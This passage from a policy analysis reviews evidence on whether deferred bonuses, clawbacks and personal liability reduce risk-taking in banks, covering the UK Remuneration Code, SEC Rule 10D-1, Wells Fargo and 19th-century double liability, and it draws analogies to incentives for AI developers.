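The experiments used small stakes, and students may not behave like bankers. As Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka point out, the cap in the later experiment also limited total pay, whereas the real cap only limited bonuses relative to fixed pay. The more important difference for deferral is that the malus condition covered the next period in a game, while a real banker might wait five years and discount the money heavily. The experiments are therefore evidence about the threat of losing a bonus, but provide little evidence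 about whether the threat still works after a long delay.

### Systemic risk after the 2010 code

The 2010 Remuneration Code is the closest thing to a test of how deferring bonuses affects risk in real banks. It required banks to defer at least 40 percent of a material risk-taker's bonus for at least three years. But it also introduced the requirement to pay half the bonus in shares, so a study of the code can't isolate the effect of the delay.

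*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) compared British banks with other British companies. It measured how much each firm contributed to systemic risk, the risk of trouble across the whole financial system, and how sensitive the firm was to it. After 2010, both measures rose at banks and non-banks, but less at banks. The code may therefore have limited the increase at banks, but they still became riskier by these measures.

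The banks' chief executives also left more often than those of other British companies, even though nobody had forced them out. Kleymenova and Tuna regard this as a possible unintended drawback. It would be one if the banks lost their ablest people, but if those who left were the most attracted by pay for taking risks, their departure may have been part of how the code worked. We can't tell which happened from the turnover figures alone.

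An earlier version of the research used data on 2,470 executives at 532 British companies from 2006 to 2012, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016). Shares in the affected financial firms rose 5 percent in the three days around the code's announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect it to harm the firms much.

The main weakness is the comparison group. Non-banks, such as supermarket chains, did not face the new banking regulations that followed the crisis, so the gap between banks and non-banks includes the effect of all those regulations. Comparing British banks with foreign ones should help, but later researchers disagree about what that comparison found. Sakalauskaite and Harris say the result holds against banks in other jurisdictions, while De Angelis and colleagues report that it does not hold against either EU or American banks. The second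 account seems more likely to be right, because Kleymenova and Tuna claim an improvement only against other British firms in their own summary.

If De Angelis and colleagues are right, the lack of a difference from EU banks is not strong evidence against deferral. The British code, enacted in late 2010, implemented pay rules that took effect across the EU in January 2011, so both groups of banks faced much the same deferral rule from about the same time. The lack of a difference from American banks is stronger evidence against the code, because the United States had much weaker rules on bonuses. But American banks also faced tougher capital rules and stress tests in those years, which could have reduced their risk by as much as the British code reduced risk at British banks.

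### The removal of the bonus cap

The British government announced in September 2022 that it would abolish the bonus cap, and regulators removed it in October 2023. The EU kept its cap, so De Angelis and colleagues used EU banks as a comparison group for British banks from the start of 2021 to the end of 2025. If large bonuses encourage tail risk, that risk should have risen at the British banks.

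Neither of two measures of bank risk rose significantly at British banks relative to EU ones. The first was the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a bank's default and cost more when investors think default is more likely. This measure covered 16 British and 44 EU banks, and the price of shorter-term swaps did begin to drift upwards in early 2025. The second was the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days, for 6 British and 27 EU banks.

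This offers little reassurance, because six banks is a very small sample for studying rare events and the data cover only about two years after the cap ended. A dangerous position can go years without showing a loss, as with the trader in the earlier example. Default insurance prices help because they reflect expected future losses, but only from risks that investors can see.

Other kinds of risk did increase. The British banks' shares became more sensitive to movements in the whole stock market. This sensitivity, called beta, rose by about 0.3 after the first announcement and was still about 0.2 above its starting level after the formal removal. An increase of 0.2 means when the market falls by 10 percent, a bank's shares typically fall by about 2 percentage points more than before. British banks also borrowed more relative to their own funds than EU banks did.

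Market risk rose and tail risk did not, possibly because executives can protect themselves against market risk. An executive whose bonus depends on the share price can offset a general market fall by trading in the market as a whole, but has no similar way to offset losses specific to the bank.

Relative to EU banks, total pay per top manager rose by about 19 percent, with variable pay up 32 percent and fixed pay down 15 percent. Shareholders did not seem to benefit, since share prices did no better than at EU banks and the return on shareholders' money fell by about 2.6 percentage points. De Angelis and colleagues think removing the cap made banks compete harder for staff, which raised costs for all of them.

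The timing casts some doubt on the result for market risk. The increase was larger after the cap's removal was announced, while the cap was still in force, than after it was removed. Managers may have acted in anticipation of the removal. But the announcement was part of the government's "mini-budget" of September 2022, which caused turmoil in British markets. De Angelis and colleagues reply that the turmoil was brief and the increase in beta persisted. The increase also remained significant when they assumed that British and EU banks would have diverged slightly anyway, but the divergence they allowed for was only a tenth as large as the biggest one before the announcement, which isn't a very demanding test.

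Colonnello and colleagues compared EU and American banks around the cap's introduction in 2014 and, according to De Angelis and colleagues, found that market risk rose at the EU banks afterwards. If imposing the cap and removing it both appear to raise market risk, something other than the cap is probably responsible in at least one case. De Angelis and colleagues think the earlier comparison is the less reliable one, because most EU banks outside Britain were already paying bonuses below the limit and were still recovering from the eurozone debt crisis.

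This tests a change in how large bonuses can be, not in how long they are deferred, because the standard British deferral periods stayed the same from the first announcement until October 2025, close to the end of the data. Removing the cap also made more of each top manager's pay subject to malus and clawback, because variable pay replaced some fixed pay. The results therefore reflect both a bigger reward for success and a bigger sum to lose, which could push behaviour in opposite directions.

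### Executives' incentives before the 2008 crisis

Before the crisis, some chief executives could sell their shares and options much sooner than others, which provides indirect evidence about the effects of delay. Kolasinski and Yang (2018) studied American financial institutions and, as De Angelis and colleagues summarise it, found that firms whose chief executives could cash out sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). These firms were also more likely to get into financial distress and had lower risk-adjusted share returns during the crisis.

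Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests. Executives who fully share those interests can still take large risks if the shareholders want them to. This finding is compatible with Kolasinski and Yang's seemingly conflicting result because they measured how soon executives could sell their shares, which is closer to what a deferral rule changes.

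An executive's shareholding at the start of a crisis also excludes shares already sold. Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that the top executives at Lehman and Bear Stearns had already taken out a combined $2.4 billion or so. Longer deferral would have left more of that money at risk.

None of this shows that short-term pay caused the bad decisions. Boards choose how to pay their chief executives, and a board that planned to expand into subprime lending might well have hired someone who wanted to be paid quickly. Cerasi and colleagues note in their draft that Cheng and colleagues argue high pay before the crisis reflected the greater risk of the job and did not cause that risk. Other research on bankers' incentives in this period is mixed. Erel and colleagues found no connection between chief executives' incentives and their banks' holdings of highly rated mortgage securities, but DeYoung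 and colleagues found that stronger incentives to take risk were associated with riskier banks.

### Why capital rules blur the answer about risk

Researchers know more about deferral's effect on pay than on risk, largely because they can observe pay for each person. When deferral periods lengthened in 2016, they could compare affected and unaffected colleagues at the same bank, and any other reform that applied to the whole bank would have affected both groups. Risk is usually measured for the bank as a whole, so there is no unaffected group to compare, and the figure reflects every reform of those years.

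The largest of these reforms was Basel III, an international agreement that raised banks' capital requirements, made them hold more assets they could sell quickly, and tightened supervision. These changes would reduce risk even if bonuses had stayed the same.

Suppose that new capital rules cut a bank's risk by 7 points on some scale and deferral cuts it by 3. The apparent effect of deferral then depends on whether the comparison banks also faced the new capital rules.

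| Comparison group | New rules it faces | Apparent effect of deferral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies outside banking | Neither | 10 points |
| Foreign banks with similar pay rules | Capital rules and deferral | 0 points |
| Foreign banks without pay rules | Capital rules only | 3 points |

Only the last comparison gives the right answer, and only if the capital rules had the same effect in both countries. If the foreign rules were stricter and cut risk by 10 points, the apparent effect of deferral would be zero. If instead deferral did nothing and capital rules cut risk by 10 points everywhere, the comparison with non-banks would still give 10, and the comparison with either group of foreign banks would give zero. De Angelis and colleagues describe this pattern for the 2010 code, with an improvement against non-banks that disappears against other banks. Their finding could therefore occur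 whether or not deferral works.

Capital rules can also hide the effect of pay. If a bank is already close to the most risk its regulator will allow, a trader with a bigger bonus may want to take more risk but be unable to. De Angelis and colleagues suggest this as one reason why tail risk did not clearly rise after the bonus cap ended. If they are right, incentives still matter, but their effect would be visible only where other limits on risk are weak. In the model by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, pay rules likewise have less to correct when capital requirements are high.

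Better evidence could come from Britain, which shortened the deferral period for senior managers in October 2025 but left it at four years for many of their colleagues. Researchers could again compare people within the same bank, under the same capital rules. To study risk as well as pay, they would need records of what each person did, such as how often traders exceeded their limits.

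## Taking back money already paid

American companies have recovered very little of the pay they had already handed out, although the law now requires listed companies to try. The best evidence that personal liability makes bankers more careful comes from the 1870s, when, under a much harsher rule, the heads of American banks could lose their own property if the bank failed.

### From trigger to repayment

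Suppose a company pays its chief executive a $1 million bonus for reaching a profit target. Two years later it discovers that it overstated the profit and has to publish corrected accounts (a restatement). The correct profit would have earned a bonus of $600,000. The restatement triggers the clawback, and the excess is $400,000. The company demands that sum from the chief executive and then has to collect it.

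The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires companies to calculate the excess this way. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) also covers bonuses that the board adjusted. If the formula gave $3,000 but the board paid only $2,000, and the corrected formula gives $1,800, the executive owes $200. If the board added $1,000 and paid $4,000, the executive owes $1,200, as long as the bonus plan would still have allowed the extra $1,000.

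A bonus that depends on the share price is harder to recalculate, because nobody knows what the price would have been if the accounts had been right. The SEC accepts a reasonable estimate, but the company has to document how it arrived at the figure.

The executive may already have paid tax on the excess. At a tax rate of 40 percent, the chief executive in the example kept only $240,000 after tax but must return the full $400,000. Tax law determines whether the executive gets the other $160,000 refunded. Some commenters on the SEC's proposal thought this punished executives. The SEC replied that if the tax authorities chose not to give relief, shareholders should not have to provide it.

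Some executives put their property out of reach. In 2009, when calls to sue bankers personally were loudest, Lehman's former chief executive Dick Fuld sold a $13.5 million house in Florida to his wife for $100, according to the economics site VoxEU. Others are hard to find. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) mentions a company that gave up seeking repayment because it could not contact its former executives.

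The board may also prefer not to try to recover the money. *Where are the Clawbacks?* (Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson) collects several explanations. A lawsuit can cost more than it recovers, especially if the executive is ready to fight it, and a company that pursues its executives may have trouble hiring good ones later. Some academics suspect that boards adopt clawback policies they never intend to use.

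In the earlier example of the safe and risky strategies, with 60 percent of the bonus deferred, clawing back the 40 percent already paid changes the banker's choice only if the bank succeeds in collecting it at least about 89 percent of the time. If the bank collected it half the time, the risky strategy would still be worth about 81 to the banker, compared with 77 for the safe one.

### Section 304 and Rule 10D-1

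Congress passed the older of the two American clawback laws, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits* (2002), applies when a company has to restate its accounts "as a result of misconduct". The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay their bonuses and share-based pay for the 12 months after the company first published the false accounts, and hand over any profit from selling the company's shares in those months. The text does not require the misconduct to be their own.

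The SEC enforces section 304 but was slow to start. It first brought a case under that section alone in July 2009, when it sought $4 million from a former chief executive of CSK Auto, a company accused of accounting fraud.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required the SEC to write a broader clawback rule that did not depend on misconduct. The SEC adopted it as Rule 10D-1 in 2022. Stock exchanges must now delist any company that does not have and follow a policy for recovering excess pay. The SEC justifies the rule as fair to shareholders, because executives should not keep money they would not have received if the accounts had been right.

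| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A restatement resulting from misconduct | A restatement for any reason, including some smaller errors |
| People who must repay | Chief executive and chief financial officer | All current and former executive officers |
| Pay at risk | 12 months after publication of the false accounts | Three financial years before the company had to restate |
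| Amount | All bonuses and share-based pay, plus profits from share sales | Only the excess over what correct accounts would have earned |
| Who must act | The SEC | The company |

Rule 10D-1 leaves the board little discretion. A company can give up on recovery if it has already tried to get the money back and outside help would cost more than the amount owed. The other exceptions are for conflicts with some foreign laws and with the tax rules for broad retirement plans. The company cannot reimburse an executive for the pay it recovers.

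But the rule covers only pay that depends on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price. Salary is exempt, and so are shares that an executive earns just by staying for a set time. Bonuses for operational goals, such as opening a certain number of stores or completing a project, are also exempt, so a bonus for releasing an AI model on schedule presumably would be too.

Neither law applies to a bad risk that the company accounted for correctly. If a bank lost billions on reckless loans but had reported them properly, its executives could keep every bonus. The three-year window would also miss a lot of slow harm, whereas British clawback lasts at least seven years and can apply when risk management fails.

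The SEC's decision to include smaller errors was controversial. Peirce (2022), an SEC commissioner, wanted the rule to cover only errors serious enough for a full restatement and thought it applied to too many employees. She argued that a pay rule was the wrong remedy if companies were misjudging how serious their errors were.

Dunshee (2020) describes research by Thompson on errors between 2004 and 2015 that companies had treated as minor revisions. Of these, 45 percent met at least one of the guidelines for a full restatement. The companies may have wanted to avoid clawbacks, which a full restatement could trigger and a revision usually could not. If so, the narrower trigger was encouraging companies to play down their errors, and the SEC was probably right to extend it to revisions. An AI developer whose staff lost pay after a "serious" incident would have a similar reason to classify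 incidents as minor.

### How rarely companies recover pay

Before Rule 10D-1, companies almost never used clawbacks. Christensen and colleagues searched for them in company filings and compared the results with 6,736 restatements from 2004 to 2019. They found 11 clawbacks, which they matched to 15 restatements. The median recovery was $239,349, or 6 to 7 percent of the pay in question.

Many of those restatements corrected honest mistakes, so the total exaggerates how often a clawback was due. The 500 restatements that involved fraud or an SEC investigation are a fairer comparison, and companies clawed back pay after only about 1 percent of them. Companies with a clawback policy accounted for about a fifth of all the restatements, but even they seldom used it. The SEC pursued slightly more clawbacks than the companies did, with 24 cases connected to restatements, none of which overlapped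 with the companies' own.

Companies don't seem to have replaced most clawbacks with less visible punishments. If boards were quietly taking money back, incentive pay should fall after a restatement involving alleged misconduct, but Christensen and colleagues found that it did not seem to. They also found that clawbacks were less likely when a company dismissed its chief executive or chief financial officer, so some boards may treat dismissal as punishment enough. But by their count, companies dismissed one of the two around the time of only 1.8 percent of these restatements, too few to explain most of the missing clawbacks.

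Thirteen of the 15 matched restatements came after the SEC's first case brought under section 304 alone. Companies may have acted once they believed the SEC would. But clawback policies were also spreading quickly, from 1 percent of companies in the S&P 1500 share index in 2000 to more than 60 percent in 2013. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

Rule 10D-1 has made clawbacks more common, though they are still rare. Companies must now state in their annual reports whether they corrected an error and whether the correction required them to check for excess pay. The analyst Olga Usvyatsky has counted these disclosures. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) gives the yearly totals, and Ervine's *Clawbacks* post (2026) gives the latest figures.

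| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies reporting a corrected error | 289 | 235 | 142 |
| Companies reporting a check for excess pay | 53 | 90 | 57 |
| Companies disclosing a clawback | 2 | 8 | 4 |

In a survey by Mark Borges of the pay consultancy Compensia, summarised by Ervine in August 2026, 19 of the 118 companies that reported the results of their checks found that executives owed them money. They had recovered $9.8 million in total, including a single recovery of $3.8 million. The median recovery was $193,000. Two companies waived repayment.

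Several companies recovered part of that $9.8 million by cancelling shares they had not yet handed over. This complies with the SEC's rule, which treats a bonus as received when the company reaches the financial target, even if payment comes years later. Cancelling unpaid shares is in effect malus, so companies collected even less than $9.8 million from people who already had the money.

Board reluctance is a less convincing explanation here, because the rule gives boards so little choice. In 99 of the 118 cases, the company concluded that nobody owed anything. The error may not have affected the figure the bonus depended on, or the executives may have missed their target even on the inflated accounts. The rule is also new and applies only to pay received after the exchanges' standards took effect in October 2023. Restatements in the next few years will involve more pay that is subject to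 the rule, so recoveries may well increase.

Outsiders may soon find it harder to check a company's conclusion. In May 2026 the SEC proposed simpler reporting for companies whose publicly traded shares are worth less than $2 billion, about 80 percent of public companies. *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (Kesner and Weinstein, 2026) explains that these companies could omit their account of how they set executives' pay and several detailed tables of what executives received. The summary mentions no change to the clawback rule itself.

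### Wells Fargo and clawback for misconduct

Some large recoveries have come from policies that go further than the law. *Clawback Provisions that Go Beyond SEC Requirements are Prevalent Among Large-Cap Companies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) found that 80 percent of the 45 large companies surveyed had broader policies than the SEC required. Some boards can take back pay for misconduct even if the accounts were correct.

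Wells Fargo, one of the biggest American banks, is the best-known example. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The accounts earned the bank very little, and it did not have to restate its results, so Section 304 did not apply and Rule 10D-1 would not have either.

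The board acted anyway, as its independent directors reported in April 2017. It first cancelled share awards that it had not yet handed over, worth about $41 million for the chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $19 million for Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division responsible. After the directors' investigation, it cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's share options and took back $28 million it had already paid Stumpf.

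Only the $28 million, about a fifth of the total for the two executives, was clawback in the strict sense. The bank could cancel the rest because it still controlled the shares and options, so the case supports deferring pay at least as strongly as it supports clawback. Even so, the $28 million from one person was nearly three times what all the companies in Borges's survey had recovered.

The decision was also not entirely voluntary. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the bank's sales practices in December 2013, but the board did not take any pay from Stumpf until regulators imposed the penalties and senators questioned him in public. A board with the power to claw back pay may need outside pressure before using it.

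McDonald's recovered even more from one person, its former chief executive Steve Easterbrook. He returned $105 million after the company alleged that he had fraudulently covered up sexual relationships with employees, according to Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements*. In both cases the board could point to a serious wrong that had become public. It would be much harder to recover such sums from an executive who had approved a risky product in good faith.

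### What companies do differently under a clawback policy

A clawback could change behaviour even if companies rarely collect, provided that executives fear it. In *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023) found that American companies with clawback policies had less volatile share returns, invested more conservatively and made more cautious decisions about financing. Their 2019 version of the paper also reported that these companies did more to manage legal risks and the risk of cyberattacks before anything went wrong, but the abstract of the published version doesn't repeat that finding.

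The problem is that these companies chose to adopt their policies. A board that has become worried about risk might adopt a clawback, appoint a more cautious chief executive and cut back on borrowing in the same year. The company would become safer, and the clawback would appear to be the cause. Babenko and colleagues tried to address this by matching adopters with similar companies and using statistical methods to isolate the policy's effect. But matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a board's new attitude to risk.

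Remesal (2018) approached the same problem through directors who sit on several boards. When one company adopts a clawback, a shared director may bring the idea to another, for reasons that depend less on the second company's own condition. Adoption reduced earnings manipulation at companies that already had fewer independent directors. It was also associated with long-term pay that was more sensitive to performance, so these boards changed the rest of the pay package too.

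Executives can also respond by changing what they manipulate. According to Christensen and colleagues, Chan and colleagues found that companies with clawback policies manipulated their accounts less but changed real business decisions more to improve short-term results. For example, an executive might postpone maintenance or research to reach a profit target. The accounts would be accurate and need no restatement, but the company could be worse off.

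Babenko and colleagues conclude that shareholders benefit on average from the lower risk. The gains were greater at companies that had done wrong before, spent less on research and had fewer opportunities to grow. The leading AI developers spend heavily on research and expect to grow very fast, so their shareholders might gain less from caution. In that case, they would have little reason to adopt a strong clawback policy voluntarily, even if the public might gain a great deal from it.

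Rule 10D-1 allows a better test because companies could not choose whether to follow it. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that had no clawback policy before the rule with companies that already had one. The newly affected companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and released their earnings faster, according to *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay*, from the Leeds School of Business. Their shares also rose by about 1 to 2 percent around the SEC's main announcements.

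Chief executives' pay did not rise to compensate for the new risk of clawback, and boards did not move it away from performance-based bonuses. Richter (2025) reports in *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting* that some companies even tied more of it to measures subject to clawback. In Britain, by contrast, banks seem to have paid senior staff more when bonuses were deferred for longer. The difference is probably that executives stood to lose less under the American rule. Longer deferral affected every bonus, but only eight companies in the United States disclosed a clawback under the new rule in 2025, and the rule applies only to the excess pay.

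The comparison is still imperfect. Companies without a policy in 2022 had resisted a practice that was already common, so they probably differed from the others in ways that also affected their accounting. The rule was also stricter than many voluntary policies, so companies in the comparison group may have had to improve too, which would hide part of the effect. Errors can take years to surface, so it is too early to know whether misreporting has fallen.

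Investors had reacted in a similar way when the SEC first proposed the rule in 2015. In *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions*, Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani (2025) found that shares in companies without a clawback policy rose by 0.6 percent more than expected, while shares in companies that already had one saw no significant change. Investors apparently thought the benefits would exceed the costs. These share movements are evidence of the rule's value to shareholders, but not of whether the companies became less dangerous to anyone else.

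The finding that companies spent more on accountants is probably the most useful one for AI, because the money went toward preventing the particular event that triggers a clawback. If only a narrow list of harms triggered a clawback for AI developers, they would have a reason to prevent those harms and much less reason to look for others.

### Bankers who could lose their own property

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) studies a much larger threat, the "double liability" that shareholders in America's national banks faced in the nineteenth century. Someone who had put $1,000 into a bank that failed could lose that money and then owe up to $1,000 more to the bank's creditors. Bank presidents, who ran the banks, were often large shareholders. In a sample of about 100 in New England, the median president owned 12 percent of the bank.

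How much a president could lose depended partly on when he married. Under the old common law, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. Between 1844 and 1862, each New England state passed a law protecting the wife's property, but only for couples who married afterwards.

In VoxEU's example, a banker with $100 marries a woman with $100 and invests $75 in his bank. If the bank fails, the household still has $125. A couple who married under the old law could have to pay depositors $75 of that, while one who married under the new law could lose only the $25 left in the husband's name.

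Koudijs and colleagues used marriage records and the census to trace bank presidents, then compared their banks from 1867 to 1880. In 1873, the average bank had loans and securities worth 134 percent of its capital. The figure was about 7 to 10 percentage points higher at banks whose presidents had married under the new laws. The difference was greatest for presidents with relatively rich wives, as would be expected if the protection caused it.

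The protected presidents were also slower to write off bad loans and made more loans that broke the banking rules. Their banks did worse in the long depression that began with the financial panic of 1873. From 1877 their additional losses came to about 5 percent of their 1873 capital. They also lost more deposits, and by the end of the decade they had cut their lending by about 8 percent more than other banks.

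One protected president, Elijah Drew, founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872. His wife inherited $250,000 the following year. Drew kept little cash in reserve, made a large loan that turned out to depend on property speculation in Texas, and paid dividends against the bank examiner's advice. When the bank collapsed in 1877, the regulator collected none of its $140,000 claim against Drew. His main asset was a hotel with debts greater than its value. His wife had promised to support the bank, but withdrew the promise once the scale of the losses became clear.

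Not every such risk ended badly. Edwin McNeil, another protected president, broke the rules by lending mostly to one local railroad. The railroad survived the depression, and McNeil's bank went on paying good dividends.

This is the cleanest causal evidence on personal liability in banking because the bank's own choices did not determine a president's protection. Massachusetts changed its law in May 1855. Two presidents of the same age could run banks in the same county under the same regulator, and one could have much more to lose because he had married in 1854 rather than 1856. Presidents had usually married many years before the study period. By contrast, companies choose when to adopt clawback policies, and national pay rules arrive along with other reforms.

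Koudijs and colleagues tested several other explanations. Protected presidents were about ten years younger on average, but the difference in risk remained when the team compared presidents of similar age. They found no sign that future bankers had delayed their weddings to get the protection. Riskier banks were slightly more likely to appoint protected presidents, but this tendency was not statistically significant. When the team compared only successive presidents of the same bank, the difference in loans and securities fell to 4.5 percentage points, and the evidence for it was weaker. The true effect could therefore be smaller than the main estimate.

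Heavier liability might also have stopped bankers from financing worthwhile but risky businesses. To test this, the team checked whether about 1,000 manufacturers had adopted steam power, which was expensive to install. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether protected presidents controlled that capital. Koudijs and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. It covers one technology, and steam engines were already well understood by 1870, so it is weak evidence about investment in something as uncertain as a new AI system.

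Between 1870 and 1879, the regulator demanded $6.8 million from shareholders of failed banks and collected 41 percent of it. That is well below the 89 percent collection rate in the banker example, yet bankers with more to lose still took less risk. A weak threat changes nothing in the example because the banker has only two options, whereas a real bank president could respond by lending a little less.

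A modern clawback might have a much smaller effect because less is at stake. Double liability could take a large part of a family's wealth, and it applied whenever the bank could not pay its creditors, whether or not anyone had done wrong. Rule 10D-1 takes back only the excess part of a bonus. An executive with a fortune from earlier years could lose that and hardly notice, much as a bank president with a rich wife had less to fear from his bank's failure.

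The banks also differed greatly from modern ones. They were small and local, no government insured their deposits, and nobody expected a rescue, so depositors had good reason to watch the president closely. Koudijs and colleagues consider the lack of government guarantees a strength of the study, because it isolates the effect of personal liability. But the study leaves open how well liability works when guarantees give shareholders a reason to want more risk. The New England presidents received a flat salary, and many held enough shares to control the bank. By contrast, a modern board can offset an executive's liability by offering a larger reward for success.

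## Why hidden risks and overconfidence weaken later penalties

A later penalty changes a decision only if the person deciding expects to pay it. Someone who knows about a risk may hide it, expecting to collect the reward and leave before the harm appears. Even a huge penalty will have little effect on someone who sincerely thinks the risk is tiny. Deferral and clawback help somewhat with concealment and much less with sincere error.

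### Imitating skill with hidden risk

Suppose a skilled fund manager can beat a safe investment by 4 percent every year. After five years the fund should be about 22 percent ahead. The investors agree to pay the manager £1 million at that point, but only if the fund is that far ahead.

A manager with no skill can aim for the same record by gambling. Every year, the manager makes a bet that adds 4 percent to the fund about 96 percent of the time and otherwise loses all of it. Until a bet fails, the two managers' returns are identical. The gains and losses cancel out on average, so finding such a bet takes no talent. Selling insurance against a market crash works roughly this way. The chance of winning five times in a row is 1 ÷ 1.04⁵, or about 82 percent, so the unskilled manager would receive about £822,000 on average.

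A longer wait makes imitation harder, but only slowly.

| Years before the investors pay | Lead the fund must have by then | Imitator's chance of collecting the fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 22% | 82% |
| 10 | 48% | 68% |
| 20 | 119% | 46% |

Even these figures depend on the imitator having to keep matching the skilled manager until the fee is paid. If the investors set the fee after five years and hold it for another five, the imitator can move the fund into the safe investment, and the chance of collecting stays at 82 percent. Clawback makes no difference either, because nothing goes wrong after the gambling stops.

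Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, prove that managers with no special ability can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior investment results and capture a sizeable part of the fees intended for skilled managers. That part remains substantial even if the scheme postpones payment, claws back fees or imposes outright penalties.

*Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* proposes such a penalty, a negative fee after very poor results. In the five-year example, the penalty would have to be about £4.6 million to make imitation unprofitable. But if managers had to lock up that sum in advance, a skilled one would lose about £1 million in extra returns, equal to their whole fee.

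*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) makes deferral look more useful. In its model, investors judge a manager's skill from the fund's returns, and the manager can secretly gamble to look better. The most effective gamble is to take on hidden tail risk. Impatient managers are more likely to do this, and so are "fallen stars" who began well and then disappointed.

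Makarov and Plantin propose adjusting the payment dates to the manager's cumulative results, since a gamble can distort a record only for a time. A fixed wait, like Britain's four years, doesn't adjust in this way. Their contract removes the reason to gamble. Preventing unskilled managers from earning fees is a different aim, so the two results are probably compatible.

Foster and Young conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. An investor who could see a manager selling crash insurance would know about the risk before a crash.

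An AI developer's clean safety record would have the same weakness as the imitator's returns. Suppose careful developers have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster within five years, careless ones have a 5 percent chance, and half of all developers are careful. After five years without a disaster, the chance that a given developer is careful has risen only from 50 to 51 percent. The developer's test results and its stated reasons for releasing the system would probably be much better evidence of whether it was careful.

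The analogy with fund managers is inexact because a manager can close a dangerous position before anyone notices it, while a developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download. Long deferral could therefore catch more of the harm from published models than it does in a fund.

### Bankers who believed in the boom

The imitator knows about the hidden risk, but many of the people who made bad decisions before 2008 may not have. *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Stulz, 2009) reports that the median bank chief executive in its sample held a $36 million stake in the bank in 2006. The typical stake was worth more than ten times that year's pay. Most chief executives did not sell before the crisis, and they lost heavily.

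Bhagat and Bolton (2011) contrast this account with the view that pay schemes led executives to take risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. Both accounts can be partly true, since the top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had already taken fortunes out of their firms.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, separated bankers' beliefs from their job incentives by studying the bankers' purchases and sales of their own homes. They picked mid-level managers who worked on securitization, the business of packaging mortgages into investments, from the attendance list of a large 2006 industry conference. They compared these managers' transactions with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders.

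The managers increased their exposure to housing between 2004 and 2006, often by buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold their houses or at least avoided buying more. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups.

Large bonuses could explain some of the purchases, but the stock analysts worked at similar firms and probably received similar bonuses. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing shares. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so their purchases are weaker evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. Still, it is hard to believe that most of them expected a national crash and bought a second home anyway.

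Incentives still matter when beliefs are sincere. A lender that earns fees on every loan has little reason to check borrowers carefully, and even less if it thinks house prices can only rise.

### A penalty multiplied by a mistaken probability

The banker in the earlier example chooses between a safe bonus of 100 and a risky one of 130 that a collapse would cancel. If the bank defers the whole bonus, a banker who knows that the true chance of collapse is 30 percent chooses the safe strategy. But a banker who puts the chance at 20 percent values the risky strategy at 130 × 0.8, or 104, and takes the risk. The break-even point is about 23 percent, so anyone whose estimate is lower will choose the risky strategy even with the whole bonus at stake.

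A larger penalty could make up for the error. The next table shows how much the banker would have to lose after a collapse, on top of the entire bonus, for the safe strategy to look better.

| Banker's estimate of the chance of collapse | Extra penalty needed |
| --- | --- |
| 30% (correct) | None |
| 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 170 |
| 5% | 470 |
| 1% | 2,870 |

If the estimate were 1 percent, the extra penalty would have to be more than 20 times the bonus, which very few people could pay.

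The same problem can arise for an AI company even if the law makes it pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose testing a new system for another few months would cost $0.2 billion and reduce the chance of a $20 billion harm from 5 percent to 1 percent. The developer correctly believes that testing would remove four fifths of the risk, but thinks the risk without it is only 1 percent.

| | True figures | Developer's estimate |
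| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of harm without testing | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of harm with testing | 1% | 0.2% |
| Average harm prevented | $0.8 billion | $0.16 billion |
| Cost of testing | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Net value of testing | $0.6 billion | −$0.04 billion |

The developer is overconfident, so it skips the tests and releases the system. It is not acting cynically, and it would have tested if it had known the true figures. Full liability fails to prevent this kind of release.

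One response is to make developers pay more than the harm they cause. *Efficient liability law* studies an injurer and a victim who disagree about the chance of an accident. It finds that when the injurer always thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, the best rule is strict liability with damages above the actual loss. In the testing example, damages above $25 billion would change the developer's decision. But a court would have to know how overconfident the developer had been, and the same increase would make developers with accurate estimates too cautious.

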